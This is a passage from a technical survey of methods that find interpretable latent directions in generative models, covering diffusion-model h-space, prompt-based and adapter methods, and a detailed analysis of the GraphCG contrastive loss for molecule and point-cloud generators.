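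High reconstructor accuracy shows that the directions have visible effects, that few of them are duplicates, and that their effects are regular enough to recognize from many starting codes. Directions can have all these properties even if people would not describe the change each one makes as a single factor. The clearest example is the anime faces, where a reconstructor identified random directions 85 percent of the time, but the assessors found none of them interpretable.

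Methods that apply the idea to diffusion models still have this problem. *SCALEX* (2025) describes NoiseCLR, a contrastive method for these models, as one of several that depend on manual inspection to give directions a meaning. *Prompt-Guided Semantic Latent Direction Learning in Diffusion Models* also warns that directions found without labels can be hard to match to a concept the user has in mind.

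### Medical and microscope images

Label-free search is attractive for medical images because labelling them takes experts' time. Schön, Selvan and Petersen (2022), in *Interpreting Latent Spaces of Generative Models for Medical Images using Unsupervised Methods*, trained a GAN and a VAE on 246,016 slices from chest CT scans of 1,010 patients and applied the reconstructor method to both. Every configuration found eight factors, entangled to varying degrees: width, height, overall size, rotation, vertical position, thickness, breast size and position along the body. The last of these changes which slice the image shows, so both models had learned something about three-dimensional anatomy from flat images.

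Schön and colleagues compared two reconstructors, the small network LeNet and the larger ResNet-18. With 100 directions on the GAN, accuracy was 0.931 with LeNet and 0.952 with ResNet-18, and on the VAE it was 0.979 and 0.986. But LeNet produced more directions that were easy to interpret, so choosing the reconstructor by accuracy would have given the set with fewer interpretable directions. Accuracy was also higher on the VAE than on the GAN in every configuration, although the VAE's images were much less realistic, with an FID of 93.9 against 33.4.

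The first author, who had no formal training in reading medical images, named the directions. Schön and colleagues note that an experienced reader might have found more interesting ones, but that inspecting so many directions would take specialists a lot of time.

In *DiffEx*, Bourou, Mahanta and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion model whose images depend on a latent code from an encoder, then learned directions in that latent space with a version of LatentCLR's loss. This version compares the edits through a small network applied to the latent codes, without generating images, so a low loss does not guarantee that the edits look different from one another. They then generated edited images and kept the directions that most changed the output of a classifier trained to separate, for example, drug-treated cells from untreated ones.

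For breast cancer cells and the drug latrunculin B, this gave three directions from untreated to treated. One removed the cytoplasm and most of the cells, another removed the cytoplasm but kept some nuclei, and a third drew the nuclei together and dimmed the red channel, which marks the protein actin. The treatment labels identify directions relevant to the drug, but a biologist still has to interpret what each one changes. A direction can also rank highly because of a quirk in the classifier, particularly since Bourou and colleagues include the classifier's score in the latent code.

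## Finding the latent space of a diffusion model

Bourou and colleagues gave their diffusion model a compact latent code by training an encoder alongside it. Most diffusion models have no such code, so anyone searching for directions must first choose which internal vector to move.

### A noisy image at every step

GANSpace, SeFa and the reconstructor method all rely on a short code that a generator turns into an image in one pass. A diffusion model starts from pure noise, x_T, and computes a slightly cleaner image at every step until it reaches the finished one, x₀. A common form of the step is

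xₜ₋₁ = √αₜ₋₁ Pₜ + Dₜ + σₜzₜ

Here Pₜ is the network's current estimate of the clean image, Dₜ puts back part of the predicted noise, and zₜ is fresh noise. αₜ grows from near 0 to 1 as the image becomes cleaner. With σₜ = 0 the process has no further randomness, so running it backward from a real photograph gives a starting noise x_T for that photograph.

This x_T is much harder to steer than its apparent counterpart, a GAN's z. For a color image of 256 by 256 pixels, it has 196,608 coordinates, compared with 512 in StyleGAN. *Be Tangential to Manifold* (2025) describes this as a basic difference from GANs and VAEs, whose latent spaces have few dimensions. Park, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Semantic Latent Directions in Diffusion Models*, add that the noise in each xₜ hides meaningful directions and that many steps separate xₜ from the final image. Adding random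 directions to noisy images badly distorted their results.

### The narrow middle of the U-Net

The denoising network in many of these models is a U-Net. Its first half shrinks the image to a small grid with many channels, and its second half expands the grid, while side connections carry detail directly from the first half to the second. In 2022 Kwon, Jeong and Uh proposed using the activations at the narrowest point, hₜ, as a latent space, which they named h-space. In the face model studied in *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues, 2023), hₜ is an 8 by 8 grid with 512 channels, or 32,768 numbers. Each denoising step has its own grid, and an edit adds a shift to every one.

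Shifts in h-space have many of the properties that make a direction steerable. Haas and colleagues list three: a shift has the same effect on different images, a longer shift has a stronger effect, and the effects of several shifts add up. They also computed a smile direction by subtracting the average vector for unsmiling faces from the average for smiling faces. A few labelled examples were enough in h-space, while a similar result in x_T took more than 200.

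But hₜ does not encode the whole image. When Haas and colleagues swapped it between two generated images of faces, the images exchanged high-level features such as gender but kept their own backgrounds. A direction in h-space evidently has little effect on what the skip connections carry.

Kwon and colleagues used the shifted hₜ to compute Pₜ and the original hₜ to compute Dₜ. The arithmetic shows why this strengthens an edit. Suppose the shift changes the predicted noise by δ, and take σₜ = 0, αₜ = 0.50 and αₜ₋₁ = 0.51. The change reaches the next image by two routes:

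through Pₜ: −√αₜ₋₁ × √(1 − αₜ)/√αₜ × δ = −0.714δ

through Dₜ: +√(1 − αₜ₋₁) × δ = +0.700δ

If both terms use the shifted hₜ, the two changes nearly cancel. Haas and colleagues found that shifting both terms by a larger amount gives very similar edits and needs one pass through the network per denoising step instead of two.

How stable h-space is across steps depends on what is measured. *Decoding Diffusion* (2024) reports that a carefully trained direction can keep its meaning across steps, but that vectors sampled directly from h-space are noisy and inconsistent. In *Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026), however, images in different artists' styles stayed in well-separated clusters at every noise level tested. Artistic style affects the whole picture, which may make it easier to detect through noise.

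### Carrying a direction between noisy images

Park and colleagues edit the noisy image xₜ, using h-space to choose the direction of the edit. They compute the Jacobian of hₜ with respect to a single xₜ, which involves only the first half of the U-Net. Each singular value of this Jacobian has a direction v in the space of noisy images and a matching direction u in h-space. Adding v to xₜ changes hₜ along u, and the remaining denoising steps produce the edited image.

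These directions belong to a single noisy image. To reuse one on another image, Park and colleagues work in h-space, which is flatter:

1. Take the direction u that matches v.
2. Project u onto the space spanned by the leading u-directions of the new image, and rescale it to length one.
3. Convert the result into a direction in the new noisy image, using that image's own singular vectors.

To make a stronger edit, they took small steps and repeated the procedure after each one. They also made global directions by matching the most similar u-directions across many images and averaging them. This worked at the start of denoising, where the leading directions of different images overlapped far more than chance would predict. Later in denoising, the singular values were more even, and there was no small set of dominant directions to match.

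A follow-up paper, *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (Park, Kwon et al., 2023), confirmed the pattern. Directions carried over well between images at the first step, t = T, but not at t = 0.6T. The step also determines the kind of edit. Early directions changed coarse features such as hair length or a dog's breed, and later ones changed wrinkles, make-up and facial expression. A user would therefore have to find the directions for fine detail again for each image.

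The follow-up method needs no training and edits the image at only one step. Finding 50 directions took three to four minutes on one consumer graphics card, and finding three took about ten seconds. The evidence that the directions are meaningful is mostly example pictures, and some of those show entanglement. Lengthening a man's hair also turned him into a woman, and adding a beard turned a woman into a man.

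In one control, Park and colleagues edited an image along a random direction, which ruined it. After they projected that direction onto the space spanned by the leading directions, it produced a clean change such as a new pose. So the method finds a subspace in which edits don't ruin the image, but this control doesn't show that the individual singular vectors are the right axes within it.

### Principal components and edits to one image

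Haas and colleagues edit hₜ directly. To find directions for global edits, they generate many random images, record hₜ at every step, and run PCA separately for each step. The j-th direction consists of the j-th component from every step. On faces, the leading directions changed pose, gender, age and smiling. Random directions of the same length barely changed the image, and longer random directions degraded it.

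Park and colleagues had also tried PCA in h-space, to compare it with their own method, and got mostly color changes, with severe distortion or entanglement. They used 1,000 images and seem to have pooled the vectors from all steps, which would let differences between steps dominate the components. That could explain why the two groups got different results, though neither tested it.

The components missed small local changes such as closing the eyes. To find these, Haas and colleagues start from one image and compute the Jacobian of the predicted noise with respect to hₜ, through the second half of the U-Net. They use power iteration to find its leading right singular vectors, which are the shifts of hₜ that most change the predicted clean image at that step. They apply each direction found at one step to all the others, so k directions at each of T steps give k × T candidates for a person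 to look through. Some opened the mouth, closed the eyes or raised the eyebrows, and these had similar effects on other faces. A user can also mark a region and search for the shifts that change it most.

Both searches gave less interpretable directions on models of churches and bedrooms. Haas and colleagues attribute this to the training photographs, in which faces are aligned and buildings are not. A shift in h-space has separate values for each cell of the grid, so a fixed "open the mouth" shift probably works only if the mouth is in the same place in every image.

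The paper reports scores only for its labelled directions, and these show how entangled plain h-space directions can be. An edit meant to add glasses changed the glasses score by 0.32, the age score by 0.68 and the gender score by 0.66. Subtracting the overlap with the other attributes' directions, as Shen and colleagues had done for GANs, brought these changes to 0.38, 0.13 and 0.07, but the score for wearing a hat rose from 0.14 to 0.36.

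### A reconstructor and a discriminator

*Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) adapts Voynov and Babenko's reconstructor method. The reconstructor receives two images made from the same starting noise, one generated normally and the other with a shift in h-space during the earlier denoising steps. The shift for direction k is computed from hₜ by a small network and scaled by a random step size.

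In GANs, fixing the length of the directions was enough to keep the codes in the range the generator was trained on. This doesn't carry over to diffusion models because the distribution of hₜ is unknown. When Zhang and colleagues only penalized large changes to the image, the learned shifts turned every digit into the same meaningless pattern, which a reconstructor can easily recognize. They therefore added a discriminator that learns to tell shifted images from unshifted ones, and trained the shifts to fool it.

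The other obstacle was memory. Training has to trace the effect of a shift through the whole denoising process, and even for a small model of digits, storing the intermediate results of only 20 steps took more than the 24 gigabytes on their graphics cards. They solved this by running the process once, saving only the noisy images, and then recomputing the steps one at a time, from last to first, though training still used eight cards.

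| Images | Directions | Reconstructor accuracy | Human rating | FID, unshifted | FID, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 32 | 0.77 | 0.52 | not reported | not reported |
| Anime faces | 128 | 0.85 | 0.36 | 8.96 | 9.21 |
| Celebrity faces | 256 | 0.93 | 0.28 | 15.79 | 16.70 |
| Dogs | 256 | 0.87 | 0.31 | 13.24 | 12.65 |

The FID barely changed, so the discriminator kept the images realistic. As with GANs, the human rating did not rise with reconstructor accuracy. It was lowest on celebrity faces, where the reconstructor was most accurate.

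The ratings are close to those that Voynov and Babenko reported for GANs, but it is hard to tell how much the training contributed. Zhang and colleagues did not rate random directions, because these would have pushed images out of the normal range. This omission matters because random directions had done about as well as learned ones on the GAN for celebrity faces.

The learned shift depends on hₜ, so it is not strictly a fixed vector. Zhang and colleagues averaged each shift over 20 images, and then over the steps. In the two examples they show, the averages had almost the same effect as the original shifts.

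### What a prompt leaves to be found

These successes came mostly from models trained on one kind of image. Meaningful directions are harder to find in text-to-image models. In Stable Diffusion, a widely used model of this type, Park and colleagues found fewer of them, and some caused abrupt changes.

The prompt also affects which directions the search finds, because it is an input to the network and so changes the Jacobian. With the prompt "lion", all the leading directions made the animal in the picture more like a lion. With "zebra", the top five directions all had nearly the same effect, even though they were perpendicular. Across 50 captions, similar captions gave similar sets of directions. The influence of the text began to fade around t = 0.7T.

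Dalva and Yanardag (2023), in *NoiseCLR*, avoided prompts by learning vectors that take a prompt's place. Their input is about 100 unlabelled images of one subject, such as faces. For each vector d, they measure how much it changes the noise that Stable Diffusion predicts:

Δε = ε(xₜ, d) − ε(xₜ, empty prompt)

They then train the vectors with a contrastive objective like LatentCLR's. To edit an image, they add a multiple of Δε to the predicted noise. Learning 100 directions took about seven hours on one graphics card, and an edit takes five seconds.

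Dalva and Yanardag scored five of the directions with CLIP, a network that matches images with captions. The "mustache" direction raised the mustache score by 48.9 points and changed the other four scores by at most 13.2. The "child" direction raised its own score by 32.8 points but lowered the score for "Indian" by 37.7, which they attribute to biases in Stable Diffusion. Fifty participants rated the quality of the edits at only 2.65 out of 5, but they rated four other diffusion methods lower, at 1.20 to 2.19.

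More recent methods fix a prompt, generate thousands of images from it, and look for the ways those images differ. They can find only variation that the prompt leaves open. If the prompt is "a red car", color hardly varies, so they won't find a direction for it. The amount of variation also depends on the model's knowledge of the subject. Gandikota, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *SliderSpace* that images of "person" varied as much along their 50th principal component as images of "waterfalls" did along their 20th.

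### From vectors to adapters

SliderSpace turns each direction into a small change to the model's weights. It generates about 5,000 images for a prompt, describes each with CLIP's internal vector, and runs PCA on these descriptions. The components are directions in CLIP's space, which the image model cannot use. So for each component vᵢ, SliderSpace trains an adapter with the loss

1 − cos(Δφᵢ, vᵢ)

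where Δφᵢ is the change that the adapter causes in the CLIP description. The loss is zero when the picture changes exactly along the component.

The adapter is a low-rank one, known as a LoRA. It leaves a weight matrix W as it is and adds a product of two thin matrices. At rank one, which Gandikota and colleagues found to work best for a fixed amount of training, the product is a column b times a row aᵀ. For an input x and a step size s, the layer then computes

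(W + s b aᵀ)x = Wx + s(aᵀx)b

This is close to ordinary steering, except that the size and sign of the step along the fixed vector b depend on aᵀx, which measures how well the input matches a. An adapter can therefore act strongly on some parts of a picture and leave others alone, which a fixed shift cannot do. It also acts at many layers at once. However, adapters need training. Training 64 directions took just under two hours on a data-center graphics card, whereas PCA alone would give vectors almost immediately.

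Gandikota and colleagues mainly tested whether the adapters made images more varied. They applied three random adapters to each image and showed people grids of the results. In 72 percent of comparisons, people found these grids more diverse than those from the unmodified model, a distilled version that needs only four denoising steps but tends to produce similar images. A general set of adapters improved the distilled model's FID from 15.52 to 12.12, close to the slower original model's 11.72. For artistic styles, people judged the grids about as diverse as those from prompts naming real artists (54 percent of comparisons) and more useful (63 percent).

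None of these tests shows whether a single adapter changes one factor consistently. The examples are encouraging, though, since adapters found for "person" also worked on athletes and even dogs.

When Gandikota and colleagues compared predicted images directly instead of comparing their CLIP descriptions, the adapters controlled color, texture and shape. The more meaningful directions thus depend on CLIP, which learned from captioned images. No one labels factors for the search, but human-written captions still influence what counts as a difference between images.

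*ELROND* returns to vectors and does without CLIP as a judge. It takes two images, i and j, generated from the same prompt, adds noise to image i, and asks how the embedding of one word (the vector that represents it) would have to change for the model to predict image j instead. The answer is a gradient:

g = 2Jᵀ(f − zⱼ)

Here f is the model's prediction from the noisy version of image i, zⱼ is image j in compressed form, and J measures how the prediction changes with the word's embedding. If the word cannot control a difference between the images, multiplying by Jᵀ removes it. PCA or a sparse autoencoder then extracts directions from 10,000 such gradients, and the user adds one of these directions to the word's embedding.

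The correct directions were known for a small model of squares, triangles and circles, and the recovered space covered 94 to 97 percent of them. For squares and triangles, the space contained little else, but for circles, about a quarter of it was spurious. This test evaluated the space as a whole, not the individual axes.

*ELROND* can find kinds of elf without anyone listing them, though a person still has to supply the prompt "elf". *SCALEX* objects more generally that directions in text embeddings mainly reflect associations in language. *ELROND* partly answers this objection by starting from differences between images, but it can only use differences that a change of embedding can produce.

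### Models without a bottleneck

Many newer image models, including the FLUX family, replace the U-Net with a transformer, which has no narrow middle layer. Park and colleagues asked in 2023 whether such networks contain a space as regular as h-space. Methods that work through the prompt or the weights do not need such a space. SliderSpace and *ELROND* run on the transformer FLUX Schnell, although their main experiments used U-Nets.

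Another candidate latent space is inside the transformer, in a few channels with extremely large activations. *Few Channels Draw The Whole Picture* (2026) found that these channels carry much of what the prompt specifies. Copying them in the middle layers from one prompt's image into another's transferred particular attributes instead of blending the two images. Someone has to choose both prompts, so the method can control the image but does not yet search for directions without labels.

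Researchers are still working on h-space for U-Nets. *GeoNaviDiff*, published in October 2026, edits images through h-space using the asymmetric step of Kwon and colleagues.

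## Learning directions in models that generate graphs

A graph consists of nodes and edges that link some pairs of nodes. Models that generate graphs usually have a latent code that represents the whole output, which most diffusion models lack. Many are VAEs or normalizing flows, so they have an encoder as well as a decoder. The difficulty is that graphs change in discrete steps, such as the addition of a whole atom to a molecule, whereas a pixel's brightness can change gradually.

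Liu and colleagues describe their method, GraphCG, as the first to search graph generators for editing directions without using labels. It learns directions for generators that others have trained. They tested it on two generators of molecules and one of three-dimensional shapes. The three generators build their outputs in very different ways.

### From molecules and shapes to codes

In a molecular graph, the nodes are atoms and the edges are chemical bonds. *MoFlow* (Zang and Wang, 2020) represents each molecule as two arrays of ones and zeros. For ZINC250K, a set of 249,455 drug-like molecules, the atom array has 38 rows, one for each possible atom, and 10 columns, for nine atom types and an empty position. The bond array has four layers of 38 by 38 entries, for single, double, triple and absent bonds. *MoFlow* adds random noise between 0 and 0.6 to every entry so that a normalizing flow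 can treat the arrays as continuous, and this noise never changes which entry in a row is largest.

MoFlow encodes the bonds first and then the atoms, with the bonds as a second input. Each layer leaves one part of its input, x₁, unchanged and uses it to scale and shift the other part, x₂:

y₂ = x₂ × s(x₁) + t(x₁)

Subtracting t(x₁) and dividing by s(x₁) reverses the layer. The code has as many coordinates as the arrays have entries, 380 for the atoms and 5,776 for the bonds, or 6,156 in all. Decoding runs the layers backward, bonds first, and then repairs the molecule. If an atom has more bonds than its valency allows, the program reduces the order of its highest-order bond by one, for instance from double to single, and checks again. Finally, it keeps only the largest connected piece.

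In *Hierarchical Generation of Molecular Graphs using Structural Motifs*, Jin, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2020) build molecules from larger pieces called motifs. Their model, which Liu and colleagues call HierVAE, has a vocabulary of fewer than 500 motifs, mostly structures that occur more than 100 times in the training molecules. The encoder passes information from atoms to motifs and computes the latent code from the root motif's vector. The decoder starts from the root and adds one motif at a time. It chooses the motif, then which of the motif's atoms will connect, and then where they attach to the molecule built so far. Every choice depends on the latent code and the earlier choices.

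*PointFlow* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2019) represents an object such as a chair as a cloud of points on its surface. The encoder produces the same code whatever the order of the points. The decoder draws points from a three-dimensional bell curve and moves each one along a path that depends on the code, so one code can produce a cloud with any number of points. PointFlow uses no edges, but Liu and colleagues count point clouds as graphs because other methods link each point to its nearest neighbors.

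### Why a small step may do nothing or too much

Suppose MoFlow's decoder gives one atom position a value of 1.2 for carbon and 0.5 for nitrogen, and the larger value decides the atom's type. If each unit step along a direction raises the nitrogen value by 0.2, the atom stays carbon until the step size passes 3.5, then changes abruptly to nitrogen. GraphCG uses step sizes from −3 to 3, so the direction would seem to have no effect on this molecule.

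A step can also change more than it should. If it adds a bond that exceeds an atom's valency, MoFlow's repair may remove a different bond and discard any part of the molecule attached only by that bond. Without repair, about 18 percent of the molecules that MoFlow generated after training on ZINC250K broke the valency rules. In HierVAE, changing an early motif changes the options for all later ones, so a tiny change in the code can produce quite a different molecule.

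Zang and Wang describe MoFlow's latent space as "very smooth". They encoded a molecule, moved its code along two random perpendicular directions and decoded the results. Codes closer to the original mostly decoded to more similar molecules, and the structure changed gradually along a path between two molecules. This is good evidence that nearby codes give related molecules, but steering also requires a direction that changes one particular factor in the same way from many starting molecules.

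Molecular graphs also lack the fixed layout of aligned face photographs. Atoms have no natural numbering, so the atoms of a single molecule can fill the rows of MoFlow's atom array in many orders. A latent direction that mainly affects row 12 might alter a ring in one molecule and a side chain in another.

These problems matter much less for PointFlow, whose points can move by any amount and whose encoder ignores their order.

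### How entangled the latent spaces are

Liu and colleagues applied the six disentanglement scores to all three models. HierVAE's training data came from ChEMBL, a large database of molecules with known biological activity.

| Score | MoFlow, ZINC250K | HierVAE, ChEMBL | PointFlow, airplanes |
|---|---|---|---|
| BetaVAE | 0.260 | 0.178 | 0.022 |
| FactorVAE | 0.175 | 0.165 | 0.025 |
| MIG | 0.031 | 0.022 | 0.029 |
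| DCI | 0.953 | 0.114 | 0.160 |
| Modularity | 0.620 | 0.606 | 0.745 |
| SAP | 0.009 | 0.026 | 0.022 |

Based on these scores, Liu and colleagues judged the spaces to be entangled. The only exception they mention is DCI on MoFlow, but the Modularity scores aren't low either.

MoFlow's DCI of 0.953 may reflect the number of coordinates more than their meaning. DCI is higher when a predictor uses different coordinates for different factors, which is easy with 6,156 coordinates. On QM9, a data set of smaller molecules, MoFlow has only 369 coordinates, and its DCI falls to 0.727. The difference is in the expected direction, but two data sets are not enough to establish the cause.

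The low scores also depend on how the researchers defined the factors. For molecules, Liu and colleagues used software to record whether each of 11 chemical fragments was present in 10,000 samples. Some of these labels overlap heavily. For example, one covers oxygen atoms in carbonyl groups, and another covers the same atoms except those in carboxylic acids. Two such factors would be hard to separate into different coordinates, even in a very well disentangled latent code.

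For shapes, the factors were 75 bins from a histogram of surface angles, each split at its median into high and low. If every factor is equally likely, guessing gives a BetaVAE score of 0.013 with 75 factors and 0.091 with 11. PointFlow's score of 0.022 is therefore close to chance, while MoFlow's 0.260 is almost three times chance. The scores support the claim that single coordinates rarely match single fragments or bins. Other fixed directions could still match them, as the rotation argument showed.

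Liu and colleagues use these results to explain why graphs need their own method. They argue that a simple method like SeFa is enough for images because the tight spatial structure of images helps models such as StyleGAN learn well-separated factors, whereas graphs are less regular. The argument is plausible, but they did not compute the same scores for an image generator. StyleGAN also has some entanglement, since edits along its age direction added eyeglasses.

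### GraphCG step by step

GraphCG starts from the assumption that two codes edited in the same way should have something in common, even if they come from different graphs. Training keeps the generator fixed and repeats the following steps:

1. Choose two latent codes, u and v. In the perturbation version, GraphCG-P, both come from one encoded graph with different random noise added. In the random version, GraphCG-R, they come from two different graphs.
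2. Compute D directions, with D = 10 in the experiments. Each direction dᵢ is the output of a small network whose input is a fixed random vector.
3. Edit both codes along the same direction i with the same step size α. The results form a positive pair.
4. Edit one code along a different direction j with a different step size β, and pair it with the other code from step 3. This is a negative pair. A second negative pair swaps the roles of u and v.
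5. Adjust the directions so that the positive pairs match better than the negative ones.

The linear edit is the usual u + αdᵢ. The non-linear edit adds the output of another network, which takes the code, the direction and the step size as input, so it can move different codes in different ways.

To turn the assumption into a training goal, Liu and colleagues maximize the mutual information between the two edited codes, here called x and y. With H for entropy, it equals

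I(x; y) = ½[H(x) + H(y) − H(x|y) − H(y|x)]

They assume that H(x) and H(y) cannot fall below some constants a and b, which means that the codes must not all collapse to one point. This gives a lower bound:

I(x; y) ≥ ½(a + b) + ½E[log p(x|y) + log p(y|x)]

Only the second part can change, so training has to make each edited code easy to predict from the other. For this they use an energy-based model, which gives every pair a score f and turns it into a probability:

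p(x|y) = exp(f(x, y)) / A

GraphCG's score f is the dot product x·y. The constant A makes the probabilities add up to one, but computing it would require an integral over all possible codes. Noise-contrastive estimation avoids this by training a classifier to separate positive pairs from negative ones. Liu and colleagues set A to 1, use one negative for each positive, and express the model's probability as the noise probability pₙ times exp(f). The probability that a pair is positive is then

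pₙ exp(f) / (pₙ + pₙ exp(f)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−f))

The unknown pₙ cancels. If f₊ is the score of a positive pair and f₋ that of a negative pair, the loss becomes

L_NCE = log(1 + exp(−f₊)) + log(1 + exp(f₋))

plus the same two terms with u and v swapped. The full objective adds a similarity term and a sparsity term:

L = c₁L_NCE + c₂L_sim + c₃L_sparsity

Liu and colleagues intended L_sim, the average dot product between different directions, to make the directions more varied. They intended L_sparsity, the average size of the directions, to give each direction fewer active coordinates.

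A second algorithm makes the edits by generating a graph or encoding a real one, adding a chosen direction with 21 step sizes from −3 to 3, and decoding each result. A person looks at the sequences to decide which factor, if any, each direction controls. Training took at most three hours on one data-center graphics card.

### What the loss rewards

For linear edits, one can multiply out the dot products and see exactly what training responds to. For a positive pair,

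f₊ = (u + αdᵢ)·(v + αdᵢ) = u·v + α dᵢ·(u + v) + α²‖dᵢ‖²

and for a negative pair,

f₋ = (u + βdⱼ)·(v + αdᵢ) = u·v + α u·dᵢ + β v·dⱼ + αβ dᵢ·dⱼ

Training is meant to raise f₊ and lower f₋. The last term of f₊ grows with the length of the direction, so a longer direction lowers the loss if the other terms stay the same. For example, with α = 2 and the other terms at zero, a direction of length 1 gives f₊ = 4 and a loss of 0.02, while a direction of length 0.5 gives f₊ = 1 and a loss of 0.31.

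The last term of f₋ compares two directions. Step sizes are positive as often as negative, so this term averages to zero, but its spread still affects the loss. Suppose α is 2, β is 1 or −1, and the other terms are again zero. If the two directions are perpendicular, f₋ is always 0 and the loss is 0.69. If they are identical or opposite, f₋ is 2 or −2, and the losses of 2.13 and 0.13 average 1.13. The loss therefore favors perpendicular directions.

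The terms that combine a code with a direction also average to zero, and their spread raises the loss in the same way. This pushes training toward directions along which the codes stay close to zero, whereas GANSpace does nearly the opposite and favors directions with high variance. If encoded graphs hardly differ along a direction, the decoder may hardly use it.

The reward for length should have little effect in practice because the implementation normalizes each direction. The remaining effect is mostly to favor directions that differ from one another as vectors.

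That preference cannot identify a chemical factor. MoFlow is trained to produce codes that follow a bell curve of equal width in every direction. If they do, rotating all ten directions together changes neither the dot products between the directions nor the distribution of their dot products with the codes, so the expected loss stays exactly the same. For example, a set with a direction that only adds hydroxyl groups (an oxygen atom bonded to a hydrogen atom) would have the same expected loss as a rotated set in which every direction mixes that change with several others.

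The mutual-information argument does not remove this difficulty. For a given direction and step size, a linear edit adds the same constant vector to both codes, which leaves their mutual information unchanged. If the codes come from two independently chosen graphs, their mutual information is zero for every direction. A non-linear edit cannot increase it either, because processing two variables separately never increases the information they share.

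The argument works better if the direction and step size are chosen at random. Two codes edited in the same way then share information about which edit was applied, and the edit is easier to identify when the possible edits are long and differ from one another. This seems close to the original intent. The workshop version, *GraphCG* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022), states that the objective should increase the information shared within each direction and step size while making different ones more diverse. But an edit that can be recognized in the latent space does not necessarily change a single property of the graph.

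### Evidence from the paper's own tests

The scale of the codes may weaken the training signal further. If MoFlow's 6,156 coordinates each have a standard deviation near 1, two slightly perturbed copies of a code have a dot product of about 6,000, and the terms containing a direction of length 1 are tiny in comparison. The loss for positive pairs is then practically zero. The loss for negative pairs is almost linear in f₋, so only the average of f₋ matters. The terms that contain directions average to about zero, so the directions would receive almost no training signal.

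GraphCG-P trains on noisy copies of one molecule, and GraphCG-R trains on pairs of unrelated molecules. In the appendix, one of the two linear versions of these methods had identical scores for both on MoFlow, in all 18 columns for molecular structure and all 48 for chemical properties. This would make sense if the codes barely influenced training, though a mistake in compiling the tables could also explain it. On HierVAE, the scores of GraphCG-P and GraphCG-R did differ.

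The similarity term improved results considerably on HierVAE, even though it doesn't involve the codes. Liu and colleagues' main score is the percentage of edited sequences in which the molecules change in a consistent order. In one setting, adding the similarity term raised the best direction's score from 28 to 34 percent with c₁ = 1, and from 28 to 40 percent with c₁ = 2. So part of the improvement came from spreading the directions out, which requires no knowledge of molecules. On MoFlow the gains were smaller, from 22 or 20 to 24 percent.

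When directions can have negative entries, the similarity term rewards opposite directions, even though they produce the same edits with the signs of the steps reversed. This is because two opposite directions have the lowest possible dot product, −1. For ten directions of length 1, the average dot product is lowest whenever the directions add up to zero, as five pairs of opposites do. The contrastive loss instead favors perpendicular directions.

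Turning on the sparsity term changed none of the eight reported scores on HierVAE, and changed those on MoFlow by at most three percentage points. The 2024 paper's formula for the term can be read as the ordinary length of each direction. If the program computes this, the term stays constant once the directions have a fixed length, however many coordinates they use.

With non-linear edits, a step size of zero probably still adds a vector of considerable length, because the extra network's output also goes through normalization. Liu and colleagues point out that a step of zero returns the original molecule under the linear edit. On point clouds, they found that non-linear edits produced less varied shapes, even in the middle of the sequences, where the step size is zero. They suspected that the generator and the data were the cause, since they had not seen this with molecules.

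### Where meaning could enter

GraphCG's contrastive loss uses only latent codes, not the decoded graph. The 2022 version of the training algorithm lists the decoder as an input but never uses it, and the 2024 version lists only the encoder. Training therefore cannot detect whether two perpendicular directions both add hydroxyl groups, or whether a third leaves the graph unchanged.

The encoder supplies some information because it places similar molecules near each other. If the codes are spread unevenly, their dot products with the learned directions partly reflect that structure. For linear edits, however, the loss mainly steers training away from directions in which the codes are far from zero, and nothing suggests that those directions are less meaningful.

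The design of the directions may help more. Liu and colleagues' main HierVAE results use linear directions whose entries are all zero or positive. Two such vectors are perpendicular only if they use different coordinates, so the loss pushes the directions toward separate groups of coordinates. This breaks the rotational symmetry. It could also be useful in a VAE, because the encoder adds independent noise to each coordinate and so gives the axes a special role. But HierVAE's own scores suggest that its coordinates rarely correspond to single fragments, so a group of them need not either.

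That leaves the person who inspects the decoded sequences to decide what each direction means. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation of their method and of unsupervised editing in general. A varied set of directions can still be useful because it gives that person different edits to choose from. The objective then serves more to generate candidates than to detect chemical factors.

GraphCG leaves out the decoder and uses only latent codes so that it can run on any generator with an encoder, whatever the form of its output. DisCo, which compares finished images, has to trace how a small change in the code affects the output. HierVAE's discrete choices prevent this, so Liu and colleagues could not apply DisCo to it. DisCo ran on MoFlow, but training collapsed when they went from 100 to 500 molecules or from one pass through the data to five.

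A search can use decoded molecules without tracing derivatives through the decoder, for example by making an edit and measuring the result. Elabid, Brzoza and colleagues (2026) did this with labelled directions in *Molecules Meet Language*. They trained a VAE on 794,403 molecules written as strings of tokens, without property labels, and then fitted linear probes to properties that chemistry software can compute. The latent space also strongly encoded string features such as length and the number of tokens for branches and rings, so a probe that seemed to predict a chemical property could mostly be detecting string length.

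To check for this, they subtracted the part of each property that string features could predict and tested whether probes could still predict the rest. They then moved codes along the original probes' directions and measured the properties of the decoded molecules. Six properties changed steadily, including the number of heavy atoms and the polar surface area, while some others were better described by directions that varied across the latent space. Entangled molecular spaces can therefore contain usable fixed directions, although these were found using labels for each property.

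*Navigating Chemical Space with Latent Flows* (2024) replaces fixed directions with learned flows that move codes smoothly through the latent space. Elabid and colleagues describe these flows as directed toward either a chosen property or greater diversity.

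## What the discovered directions do to molecules and shapes

GraphCG learns its directions from latent codes alone, so their effect on molecules is visible only after decoding. Liu and colleagues scored how steadily the decoded molecules change along each direction and looked at examples to see what kind of change it was.

### Scoring a sequence of molecules

Each test starts from an anchor, a molecule that the generator produces at random. Liu and colleagues move its latent code along one direction with 21 step sizes, from −3 to 3 at intervals of 0.3, and decode every result. They then compute each molecule's Tanimoto similarity to the anchor, which is the number of structural features the two molecules share divided by the number that at least one of them has. The score ranges from 0 for molecules with no features in common to 1 for identical molecules.

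Along a well-behaved direction, the similarity climbs to 1 at the anchor and then declines again. To turn this peak into a steady rise, they replace the similarity s with 2 − s wherever the step size is positive, and call the result the calibrated Tanimoto similarity. A made-up sequence with only five step sizes shows the calculation:

| Step size | −3 | −1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
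| Similarity to the anchor | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Calibrated similarity | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 1.4 |

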